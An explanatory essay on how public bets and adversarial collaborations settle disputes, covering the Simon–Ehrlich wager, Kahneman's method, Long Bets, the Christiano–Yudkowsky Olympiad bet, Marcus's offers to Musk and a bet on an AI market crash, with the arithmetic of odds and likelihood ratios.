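# Public Bets and Adversarial Collaborations on What AI Can Do

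## What public bets and adversarial collaborations are

Public bets and adversarial collaborations are two ways for people who disagree to decide, before the evidence comes in, what would prove one of them right. A public bet is a wager whose parties publish their names, the terms and the deadline before anyone knows the outcome. In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents agree on methods and tests and publish the result together. Both began outside artificial intelligence. The model for public bets between scholars was a wager on the price of metals, and psychologists developed adversarial collaboration for disputes about how people think and work.

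Arguments about AI especially need such methods because people can keep making two common claims, "AI cannot really do X" and "AI will soon do X", whatever happens. The word "really" leaves room to say that a system that does X took a shortcut, and "soon" has no date, so someone can respond to a failure by waiting another year. People who make these claims may be honest, but they haven't said what would count as evidence against them.

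Naming an event and a date helps settle a bet, but it may not be enough. In 2017 the blogger who writes Nintil bet Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, $100 that no bot would beat professional players of the strategy video game StarCraft in 2018. AlphaStar, a program from the company DeepMind, then beat two professionals who play as TLO and MaNa. Yet Nintil's *A list of all my bets* lists the result as "Unclear", because AlphaStar may have won by entering commands faster than a person can. The bettors had assumed a match that was fair in this respect, but they hadn't included that in the resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide who has won. Criteria can also be too literal. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, traders now have a slang word for someone who predicted events correctly but lost on a technicality.

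### How they differ from forecasts and prediction markets

Someone who makes a forecast alone chooses the wording, risks only their reputation and often judges the result themselves. On a prediction market, many people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the current price serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability. For example, traders on Polymarket put about $3.3 million on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, most of it on "No", according to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026). Those traders accepted the question as written. In a public bet, two named sides must agree on the wording, and negotiating it often reveals what they disagree about.

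Some bettors keep their terms private. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* reports a bet between its author and proponents of the theory that COVID leaked from a laboratory, but withholds the details to avoid biasing the resolution. Bias is a reasonable worry when the verdict depends on opinion, but secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the terms until the bet is resolved.

An adversarial collaboration doesn't require money or a stated probability. Its participants usually produce the evidence themselves, while bettors mostly wait for it to emerge.

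In both methods, the judge is the person, panel or institution that applies the resolution criteria. A concession is a party's public statement that it has lost, with or without a judge's ruling. The criteria usually describe a proxy, a measurable event that stands in for the ability in dispute. For AI, the proxy is often a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The score depends partly on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. A crux is a question whose answer would change at least one side's view of the main dispute, and a proxy with flawless criteria may still not be a crux for either side.

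### Odds and implied probability

The odds of a bet are the ratio between what each side pays if it loses. From them follows the implied probability, the probability at which the bet has zero expected gain for a party:

implied probability = stake risked ÷ sum of both stakes

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill bet the economist Benjamin Moll that real output per person in the United States would grow by at least 15% within a single year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. Under the terms published as *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill pays Moll $10,000 if he loses and receives $40,000 if he wins. MacAskill's implied probability of such growth is 10,000 ÷ 50,000, or 20%, and Moll's implied probability of the opposite outcome is 80%. At those probabilities, each would expect to break even.

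If money is all that matters to them, MacAskill should accept these odds when he thinks the chance of fast growth is above 20%, and Moll should accept them when he thinks it is below 20%. The odds show only which side of 20% each estimate is on, since MacAskill could accept the same bet whether he believed the chance was 25% or 90%. At even odds, where both sides risk the same sum, the threshold is 50%.

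### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged the biologist Paul Ehrlich to a bet in *Social Science Quarterly*. Ehrlich expected a growing population to deplete the planet's resources and so raise their prices. Simon thought human ingenuity would overcome shortages. He let Ehrlich choose the materials, and Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Hannah Ritchie describes the terms in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). The bettors put $200 on each metal at September 1980 prices and agreed to compare the inflation-adjusted cost of the same basket in September 1990. If it cost more than $1,000, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. The bet had no fixed odds because the payment depended on how far prices moved. Ehrlich could lose at most $1,000,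 while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07. The wager was well drafted because it named two opponents with rival theories, a set of prices that anyone could look up and a date, and it needed no judge.

The bet was much weaker as a test of the two theories. Ritchie used price data back to 1900 to check who would have won in other decades, and the two men came out about even. If the bet had ended in 1989, nickel and chromium would have cost more than at the start. She argues that both theories were about the long run, while ten years of metal prices mostly reflect politics and short-term economic conditions. Her longer series still brings her closer to Simon's view, because prices have changed little since 1900 although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. On that reading,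 Simon was somewhat lucky to win the bet, even though he was right about the dispute.

Ehrlich did not change his mind. Donella Meadows recorded him saying, "The bet doesn't mean anything," and he compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says on the way down that things are going great. Metal prices had evidently never been a crux for him. Much of his work concerned food supply, and Ritchie wonders why he agreed to bet on materials.

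Ehrlich and Simon never agreed on a second bet. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a bet on fifteen trends, including atmospheric carbon dioxide, cropland per person and deaths from AIDS. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on human welfare itself. He said their list was like betting on the condition of a running track when the question was how fast the athletes ran. He would have lost eleven of the fifteen, but *Care to Wager Again* (2021), a study of the offer, finds that the direct measures of welfare he preferred would have mostly favoured him. Their remaining disagreement was over which measures to bet on.

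### Kahneman's substitute for critique and reply

Scholars usually conduct a dispute through a published critique, a reply and a rejoinder. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who won the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics, came to think this format nearly worthless. In a 2003 article that Unsafe Science's *Adversarial Collaborations* quotes, he called controversy "a waste of effort". In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, he says critics tend to caricature a position, refute the weakest argument in the caricature and declare the whole position destroyed. He proposed that the two sides do research together instead.

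The idea grew out of a disagreement between Kahneman and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, some forty years before the lecture. They were studying a visual effect together and disagreed about the role of attention in it. He would design an experiment, get her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory, and run it. When the result came out as he had predicted, she would find a plausible way to fit it to her theory within minutes. He did the same when she tested his. Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit", and his explanation applies to bettors as much as to experimenters. Before the result, people reason forward from the theory and have trouble finding the small amendment that would save it, so they provisionally accept the test. Once they know the result, they can easily work backward to the amendment, and they go back on their word in good faith.

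Kahneman next tried the method with Tom Gilovich and Vicki Medvec, on whether people regret what they did more than what they failed to do. A harder case followed with Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist from a rival school. It concerned the conjunction effect, a known error in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed over whether the effect disappears when the question is asked in terms of frequencies. They did not entirely trust each other, so they asked Barbara Mellers to arbitrate. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects*, named the method "adversarial collaboration" and suggested a protocol for it. They reported that the disagreement remained, and proposed to measure success by surprising results, insightful discussion and new testable hypotheses. Gary Latham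 and Miriam Erez had settled a dispute about goal-setting in a similar way in 1988, with Edwin Locke as the neutral party, but Kahneman did not know of it.

The form of an adversarial collaboration depends on how well the opponents get on. Friends can run the experiments themselves and write up the results "in two voices", as Kahneman told Big Think, so that neither has to accept the other's interpretation. Opponents with a tenser relationship need an arbiter. Opponents can also skip experiments and write a joint article that sets out what they agree on, then what they disagree on.

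Kahneman concedes that adversarial collaborations will change few minds. All three of his experimental collaborations gave messy results, and in each of them both sides made wrong predictions. He came to regard this as a merit. A researcher working alone unknowingly leans towards experiments that favour their own theory, while an opponent pushes for experiments likely to contradict it. In 2001 he and his co-authors hoped that the practice would become the norm, but it has not. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2025), published in *Theory and Society*, complains that science "rarely, if ever" requires rivals to resolve their contradictory claims.

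### Long Bets

Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly founded Long Bets, an institution for public bets, in 2002. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, operates it. In *The Million Dollar Long Bet*, Kelly calls Long Bets an "accountability mechanism" meant to encourage responsibility in people who make predictions.

Under the Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets*, a bet starts with a prediction about a matter of social or scientific importance, at least two years ahead. The predictor uses a real name, pays $50 and publishes an argument. Anyone may challenge the prediction with an argument of their own. It becomes a bet when the predictor accepts the challenger, the two agree on the stakes and the foundation approves. Each side immediately donates the same sum, at least $200, to the foundation, which invests the money and keeps half of the growth. If both bettors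 are alive at the end and agree on who won, their decision stands. Otherwise, the foundation decides. The stakes and the other half of the growth then go to a charity the winner chooses, although the foundation cannot legally guarantee this. Giving the money to charity keeps the scheme lawful in a country that restricts private gambling.

The register includes a $20,000 bet between Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil on whether a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, judges try to tell the machine from human participants. The register's most famous entry is investor Warren Buffett's $1 million bet that an index fund would beat a selection of hedge funds over ten years. His opponent, Ted Seides, conceded in May 2017, some months before the ten years were up.

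That same year the essayist and forecaster Gwern Branwen argued in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* that the site had never caught on and that the foundation should wind it down. He counted 29 bets in fifteen years, most of them made in the first few years. Buffett's bet accounted for all but $41,800 of the roughly $1.04 million then outstanding, and Buffett had not let the foundation hold the money. Among predictions that had come due, false ones outnumbered true ones by more than three to one. This should have drawn challengers looking for easy winnings, but when Branwen made offers to four predictors, only one showed interest.

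He put the failure down to neglect, to the rule of even odds and to the poor return on the stakes. The last of these he worked out. Suppose the foundation's fund earns 3% a year and the stock market 7%. A bettor who wins after t years sends a charity twice the stake, grown at 3%; a donor who simply invests has the stake, grown at 7%. With p as the chance of winning, the bet does more for charity only if

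2p × 1.03^t > 1.07^t

For a two-year bet, p must exceed 54%, and for a ten-year bet it must exceed 73%. Even certainty is not enough for bets longer than about eighteen years, such as the Kapor–Kurzweil bet, which runs for twenty-seven years.

That ceiling depends on Branwen's guess of 3%. Jeff Kaufman's *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019) assumes that the stakes earn the market's 7%, with half of the growth still going to the foundation. A $1,000 bet won after ten years then yields $2,967 for charity, compared with $1,967 from investing alone. The break-even confidence falls to about 66%. The ceiling disappears because, on these assumptions, the winner always comes out ahead by the opponent's $1,000.

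The rule of even odds is the more serious defect for disputes about AI. If one person gives an event a 5% chance and another 30%, they disagree sharply, but neither will bet on it happening at even odds. Clear terms come from the resolution criteria, so uneven stakes would not make them less clear, although the Long Now Foundation defends the rule on the ground that a plain win or loss forces clear terms. A better defence of the site is that its founders wanted a public record of who predicted what, and why, while Branwen judged it largely as a market and a channel for donations. The site keeps that record, and he found no complaints about how the finished bets had been decided. He answered that it holds hardly anyone to account because so few people use it, which is difficult to dispute on his figures.

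The foundation kept the site open, and nearly two decades after the launch Business Insider reported that it still took predictions for a $50 fee, with a $200 minimum. People who disagree about AI can easily bet without it. MacAskill and Moll agreed on terms on the social network X within two days, at four-to-one odds that Long Bets would have refused, and both keep their money until one of them has to pay.

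## Finding a claim on which the two sides disagree

MacAskill and Moll quickly found a bet, but many people who argue fiercely about AI never do. Often both sides expect the next few years to look much the same, so what happens in that time can't favor one side over the other. Others argue over a slogan that has no test.

### Why opponents may have nothing to bet on

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano ran into this difficulty in 2021. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Christiano researches how to make AI systems do what people intend. They disagreed about "takeoff", the transition from AI with modest influence to AI that transforms the world. Yudkowsky had been arguing about this since at least 2008. That year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected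 a change as gradual as the Industrial Revolution.

Christiano had proposed a test in his essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. A gradual takeoff would include this earlier period of fast growth, but an abrupt one would skip it. Yudkowsky commented on the essay live on 14 September 2021 and then discussed it with Christiano. MIRI (2021) published a transcript that November. In the discussion, Yudkowsky said he mainly expected growth to stay at 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

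The four-year test separates the two views, but it can't settle the disagreement soon, because a few more years of ordinary growth would fit both. And if Yudkowsky is right, nobody will be alive to collect on a bet. Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to the idea in the comments on Christiano's February 2022 post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth before 2045, but he called the arrangement "kind of unsatisfying", since Yudkowsky could hardly win by then unless the world ended.

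They also differed in how much they claimed to know. Yudkowsky thinks the future is hard to predict and gives few surprising events a probability above 50%, so a single event seldom proves him badly wrong. Christiano kept asking him for numbers because otherwise, in five years, each would conclude that events had supported his own view.

A slogan such as "AI cannot really reason" may not contain a forecast to compare. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* suggests that many people hold such claims in a "superposition state", from which they can settle on any belief afterwards without feeling surprised. One way to get a forecast from a slogan is to ask for the easiest task it rules out. Yudkowsky once asked a gathering of prominent AI researchers for the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. After a silence, one of them named a level of performance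 on Winograd schemas, puzzles that take common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. By Yudkowsky's account, AI reached that level in the third year, so the researcher was narrowly right.

### Comparing forecasts

To find a claim worth betting on, each side first lists what it expects to happen by a given date. Both sides then give a probability for every item on both lists and keep the items where their probabilities differ most.

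Each side needs to list its own predictions, because people are bad at guessing what their opponents expect. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including average programmers earning $10 million a year and a company spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano replied that he had never expected many such programmers. He thought spending on that scale would come only after people had faced the main danger from AI.

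Keeping the widest gaps can pick out careless guesses as easily as real disagreements, so both sides should look up the facts and revise their numbers before they fix them. Christiano blamed his own first, very low numbers partly on "adverse selection", because Yudkowsky had picked out the thing he most disagreed with. He said this in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the forecast the two eventually chose.

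The two sides should also write down how each result would change their minds. In the $500 bet, Michael Vassar asked his opponent by email what he would conclude if AI did not come close to a gold medal. His opponent answered that superintelligence would then be further away than he had thought, and that the obstacle was probably poor search algorithms, not a lack of computing power. Someone who cannot answer such a question has not found a crux, so adversarial collaborations between larger groups often begin by searching for one.

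### How much a result can show

Suppose an observer is unsure which of two forecasters to trust and gives each of them some weight. The first gave an event probability p, and the second gave it q. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, the observer multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability which that forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the event happens, the ratio of the first weight to the second changes by a factor of

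p ÷ q

The forecasters gave probabilities of 1 − p and 1 − q to the event not happening. If it fails to happen, the ratio therefore changes by a factor of

(1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)

Statisticians call these factors likelihood ratios. A value above 1 favours the first forecaster, and a value below 1 favours the second.

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 16% chance and another gives it 8%. If the event happens, the result favours the first by 0.16 ÷ 0.08, or 2 to 1, so an observer who trusted the two equally should then give the first twice the weight of the second. If it does not happen, the result favours the second by only 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.10 to 1. The second forecaster would need about eight such results, on unrelated questions, to gain as much as the first gains from a single success.

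If one forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and the other gives it 20%, both outcomes are informative. If the event happens, that favours the first forecaster by 4.5 to 1 (0.90 ÷ 0.20). If it doesn't, that favours the second by 8 to 1 (0.80 ÷ 0.10).

The gap in percentage points between two forecasts can be misleading. Forecasts of 54% and 46% are eight points apart, as are forecasts of 16% and 8%. With the first pair, neither outcome would shift the weights by more than a factor of 1.17, but with the second, the event happening would shift them by a factor of 2. The most useful claims are those that one side confidently expects to be true and the other confidently expects to be false.

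These factors are right only if a forecast reflects everything its author believes about the subject. Christiano at first wrote that if Yudkowsky won their bet, having given 16% to Christiano's 8%, he should get twice Christiano's weight. A reader objected that this was far too strong, given how little effort either man had spent on the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved the claim to a footnote. The bet compared a few hours of thinking by each man, but people wanted to compare their overall views of AI. An observer should therefore treat the calculated factor as an upper limit.

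### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky found a usable disagreement in mathematics. In their discussions in November 2021, Yudkowsky suspected he was more optimistic than Christiano about AI that proves theorems. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, offered a test. Contestants get three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day to solve them. Researchers had already announced an IMO Grand Challenge to build an AI that wins a gold medal.

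Christiano first said that this was significantly more than five years away, then gave it a chance of under 4% by the end of 2025. After a participant pointed out that forecasters on the website Metaculus gave it about 8%, Yudkowsky answered with at least 16%. Christiano then went through ten past exams, found that solving only four of the six problems had been enough for gold in more years than he remembered, and raised his figure to 8%. He kept 4% for solving the hardest problem, which he defined as usually problem 6.

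In his February 2022 post, Christiano recorded the final probabilities that an AI would win a gold medal at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 as under 8% for himself and over 16% for Yudkowsky. After emailing Yudkowsky, he began treating Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%. The stake was credit instead of money, and Christiano measured it in bits, where one bit is a factor of two. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain an eighth of a bit if none did.

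He also wrote that a gold would lead him to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He warned that the forecast mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. It was a poor test of whether progress is continuous in fields that attract heavy investment, or of extrapolating trends, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. He and Yudkowsky had also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky too could make some very surprising predictions. They found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

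#### The conditions

The Grand Challenge required the developers to publish their AI as open source before the exam. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and refused to predict it, and Christiano did not care about it either. That left the time limits, the medal threshold and the rule that the AI must exist before the exam. In 2025, before that year's Olympiad, Christiano spelled out on Manifold what he would accept:

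- The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check, but it had to settle on one final proof for each problem.
- It had to solve enough problems completely to reach the gold threshold, with no partial credit, within four and a half hours for each day's problems.
- The company had to choose the software and its settings beforehand. It could not make a hundred attempts and report the best, although a hundred companies could each make one.
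- He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and he would give it the benefit of the doubt about later adjustments if it made its attempt within a week of the exam.

By then, the deadline had been ambiguous for more than three years. Yudkowsky had spoken of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", whereas Christiano meant an AI built before the exam. An AI finished in the autumn of 2025 that solved the July problems would have satisfied the first wording but not the second. Christiano thought he would have given Yudkowsky's version a 10% chance. He wrote that if Yudkowsky claimed victory on it, they "just weren't predicting the same event". Traders also argued about whether it would count if a new model solved the 2024 exam long after its publication, until Christiano told them on Manifold that he would judge only by the 2025 exam.

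#### The result

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had solved the first five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Each system scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). Prices on prediction markets had implied that an AI gold was unlikely that year. Olympiad coordinators graded DeepMind's proofs, and the contest's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. OpenAI did not work with the organisers. It had three former medallists grade each proof and required them to agree. Its researcher Alexander Wei wrote that the model had worked in two sessions of four and a half hours each, without tools or internet access (quoted in Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, 2025).

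Christiano's terms required only one qualifying system, and OpenAI's system met them if the company's account is accurate. Its 35 points came from five complete solutions, with no partial credit. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had fixed the system in advance and made only one attempt, but the company announced the result three days after the exam, within the week that Christiano had allowed.

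The mathematician Terence Tao warned at the time that such details can turn a weak performance into a gold medal. For example, a team leader might let students work together, submit only their best solution, or silently withdraw if they failed. Tao declined to comment on any result whose method the company had not disclosed before the contest. His warning applies most to comparisons between companies, or between an AI and a student. It matters less for this bet because Christiano had already agreed that an AI could generate many proofs and choose among them, and that any number of companies could try.

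The Manifold market needed an acknowledgement from only one of the two men, so it resolved to "Yes" when Christiano confirmed the result and conceded to Yudkowsky. Another market on the same medal was worded differently, naming the Grand Challenge and a separate prize, the AI Mathematical Olympiad, as its sources. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* records about $1 million of trading on that market, with the latest buyers of "No" paying 99.9 cents on the dollar.

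#### What the gold medals showed

By Christiano's own scoring, Yudkowsky earned one bit. Before the exam, the research group Epoch AI had explained in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* that some results would attract publicity but provide little new information. Afterwards, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) put the gold medals in that group. The five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. This doesn't weaken Yudkowsky's forecast, because if AI could already solve problems of that difficulty, it had the ability he had thought possible in 2021 somewhat before the exam.

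The sixth problem, which neither company's system solved, matters more for Christiano's defence. He had believed most strongly that the hardest Olympiad problems, especially those that need an improvised idea, were very hard for machines. He had worried that a gold medal was an unreliable test of this belief, because a program might win one on an easy exam. But Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem, so Christiano could get no credit for his prediction about it.

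Many others besides Christiano expected slower progress. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament for which the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people, including subject experts and superforecasters, who have proven records of accurate prediction. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the participants, especially the superforecasters, underestimated AI progress. The Olympiad result is good evidence that informed people in 2021 and 2022 expected too little of AI in mathematics, but weak evidence about takeoff, where the argument had started. When the result came, one reader of the thread admitted to having lost track of which theories had produced the disagreement.

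### Marcus's offers to Musk

Christiano and Yudkowsky at least wanted to find a bet. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the claims companies make for AI, has repeatedly offered one to an opponent who did not take it up. In the spring of 2022 Elon Musk tweeted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the power and flexibility of human intelligence, would most likely exist by 2029. Marcus drafted a $100,000 bet against it. With the computer scientist Ernest Davis he compiled five tasks, of which an AI would have to manage at least three. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, set them out:

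- "Watch movies and tell us accurately what is going on", including the characters' conflicts and motivations.
- "Read novels and reliably answer questions" about plot and character that go beyond the literal text.
- "Work as a competent cook in any old random kitchen."
- "Reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a description in ordinary language, without gluing together existing libraries.
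- "Take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature" and convert them into a symbolic form that a computer can verify.

The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and other supporters raised the total to $500,000. Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet on the Long Bets site, next to the one between Kapor and Kurzweil. Musk did not reply.

The list improved on arguing about the word "AGI" because it gave Musk's side specific things to build. It still left much for a judge to decide, since "accurately", "reliably" and "competent" have no error rate attached. A person who misunderstands one film in twenty might or might not pass. Musk could also have believed his prediction but rejected the list, for instance if he thought that cooking in a stranger's kitchen depends more on robot hands than on intelligence. Critics of the later bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage likewise complain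 that its tasks don't test what the two sides really disagree about.

In 2024 Musk said on X that there would be AI "smarter than any one human" by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that this was wrong, and moments later the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million. In an open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus asked Musk whether he would take the bet. The letter lists no tasks and names no judge, so even if Musk had accepted, the two sides would have had to agree on what "smarter" meant. Musk had also predicted that in five years the total "sentient compute" of AI would exceed that of all humans. Marcus offered no bet on that claim because he could not tell what it meant.

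Wadhwa and Marcus argued in 2022 that Musk should take the bet if he believed what he said, and otherwise admit that his predictions were off-the-cuff hunches. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly his silence suggests that he didn't believe his claim. Suppose, for illustration, that Musk would ignore 95% of public challenges when he believed his claim and 99% when he did not. His silence would then barely favour disbelief, by a ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04. Accepting would have favoured belief by 0.05 ÷ 0.01, or five to one. Silence would be strong evidence only if a sincere Musk usually answered such offers. Wadhwa and Marcus gave a reason to doubt that he would when they called half a million dollars "chump change" for him, since winning it would hardly have been worth his attention.

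The offers are better evidence about Marcus than about Musk, because Marcus publicly committed to paying if he was wrong. A refusal can also be informative when it comes with reasons, as Julian Simon's did when he turned down a bet on Ehrlich's fifteen trends. Musk gave no reason, so nobody can tell whether he doubted his prediction or only objected to the terms.

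## Setting the odds, the stakes and the payment

Two people who have found a claim to bet on can usually choose among many odds, because a bet can look profitable to both of them at once. Suppose one thinks an event has probability p and the other gives it a lower probability, q. They settle on an implied probability x, and their stakes add up to S. The person betting on the event puts in x × S, and the other puts in the rest. By their own estimates, they expect to gain

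(p − x) × S from betting on the event

(x − q) × S from betting against it

Both amounts are positive for any x between q and p. They add up to (p − q) × S, so changing the odds only moves expected profit from one side to the other. The bet creates no money. Both sides can expect a profit only because at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

In May 2025 Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster, and Remmelt Ellen, who wants to restrict AI companies and posts under his first name, bet on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025) sets out the terms. Ellen pays $5,000 if there is no crash, and Abramovitch pays $25,000 if there is one, so the implied probability of a crash is 5,000 ÷ 30,000, or 16.67%. Ellen put the chance at roughly 25% and Abramovitch at about 4%. By their own estimates, Ellen could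 expect to gain (0.25 − 0.1667) × $30,000, or $2,500, and Abramovitch (0.1667 − 0.04) × $30,000, or $3,800.

### Choosing odds within the range

Betting at the midpoint between two estimates gives both sides the same expected gain. For Ellen and Abramovitch the midpoint was 14.5%, and each would have expected to gain $3,150 from the same $30,000. But bettors who agree to use the midpoint have a reason to misstate their beliefs. If Ellen had claimed to believe the chance was 15%, the midpoint would have fallen to 9.5% and his expected gain would have risen to $4,650. If both sides move their stated estimates too far toward each other, they may decide they have nothing to bet on.

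Alternatively, one side names the odds and the other accepts or declines. The person answering has no reason to bluff and can compare the odds with their own estimate, but the person making the offer can still hide much of what they believe. Ellen first looked for an opponent in *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds*, where he mentioned that he had guessed a 40% chance of a crash that year, without precise criteria in mind. One reader thought such poor odds suggested optimism about AI. Another replied that nobody should offer 1:5 if people will accept 1:7, and a third said that this works only if nobody else is offering better odds.

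Ellen also made a mistake converting the odds into money. He proposed to pay $3,125 if there was no crash and collect $25,000 if there was one. Those stakes are in the ratio 1:8 and imply a probability of 11.1%. Odds of 1:7, which imply 12.5%, would have required him to risk $3,571. Bettors can avoid this confusion by writing down both dollar amounts.

A stricter method has one person propose the odds and the other choose which side of the bet to take. The proposer is then safest offering odds that match their honest probability, because they expect to lose nothing on average, whichever side they get. This works less well in a public dispute, where the proposer usually knows which side the opponent will take and can shift the odds in their own favor.

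Bettors choose the size of the stakes separately from the odds. Below the announcement of the crash bet, Vasco Grilo offered David Manheim $10,000 if unemployment in the United States averaged more than 8% in 2027, in return for $5,000 if it did not. Manheim accepted the odds but cut the amounts to $2,000 and $1,000, which kept his break-even probability at one third. The odds in other AI bets range from three to one between the mathematician Daniel Litt and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu to ten to one between Marcus and Brundage.

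### The bet on an AI market crash

Ellen and Abramovitch defined a crash as at least two of these three events:

- OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia, which makes most of its money from AI chips, has data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the fourth quarter of 2026.

The companies' revenues stayed far above these thresholds. Anthropic's was $4.585 billion in 2025 and $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending in October 2026, more than twelve times the threshold. In early 2026 a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* cited a CNBC figure of $13.1 billion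 for OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The commenter estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic had already passed their 2026 thresholds as well. Under the two-of-three rule, low revenue at Nvidia alone would not count as a crash, so Ellen could no longer win. Abramovitch agreed, wrote that he had asked Ellen for payment and offered to make a similar bet again. Neither man reported in that discussion that Ellen had paid.

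One of the thresholds was nearly useless from the start. Anthropic had revenue of $1.163 billion in the first half of 2025, $787 million of it in the second quarter, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). That leaves $376 million for the first quarter. Even without sales growth in April, the company would have passed $400 million for the year within about a week, a month before the bettors published their terms. Ellen could then win on this criterion only if Anthropic lost nearly all its business in 2026. Neither man could have looked this up, because the company had not yet published its accounts.

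The date in the Nvidia criterion was also ambiguous, because Nvidia's financial year runs almost a year ahead of the calendar. "Q4 2026" could mean the quarter that ended in January 2026 or the last three months of 2026. Revenue was so far above the threshold that nobody had to settle which quarter was meant.

It is more doubtful whether the terms captured a "crash." Ellen thought that investors would probably pull out while most customers kept paying for their subscriptions, and a reader pointed out that the revenue thresholds would not detect this. Ellen had first proposed measures of investment, such as a steep fall in venture capital deals. Abramovitch wanted to exclude declines caused by interest rates, tariffs or the wider market. Other measures also had faults. A company could trigger a limit on the size of its next funding round just by raising a small extra sum, and Ellen worried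 that Anthropic's executives would avoid selling shares at a lower valuation unless they had to. Ellen described the final criteria as a compromise and part of what he conceded in return for the high odds he had asked for.

In November 2026 investors did turn against AI companies. The Nasdaq-100, a technology-heavy index, fell about 17% from its October record, after being down about 20% at its lowest point, according to The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026). Nvidia's shares sank 14% after Reuters reported that US regulators were investigating its accounting, according to Mint's *Nasdaq 100 sinks 5.6% in worst week since Covid*. Yet Nvidia's data-centre revenue had just risen 110% in a year. The same month could have produced a different winner under different criteria. Manifold's *AI bubble pops in 2026*, a prediction market, would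 count a 15% fall in the Nasdaq-100 within three months if major financial media explicitly blamed a bursting AI bubble or something similar.

Share prices would not have been the right measure for Ellen either, because he had defined a crash as a broad fall in investment or customer spending, not just a fall in technology shares. His bet was a reasonable test of whether customers would stop paying for AI by the end of 2026, but it did little to test his main forecast, that investment would probably collapse by 2029.

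### Paying years later

Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect if they're right. The economist Bryan Caplan solves this problem by having the optimist pay first. His two such bets are about human extinction rather than what AI can do, but their terms address problems that any long-term bet can have.

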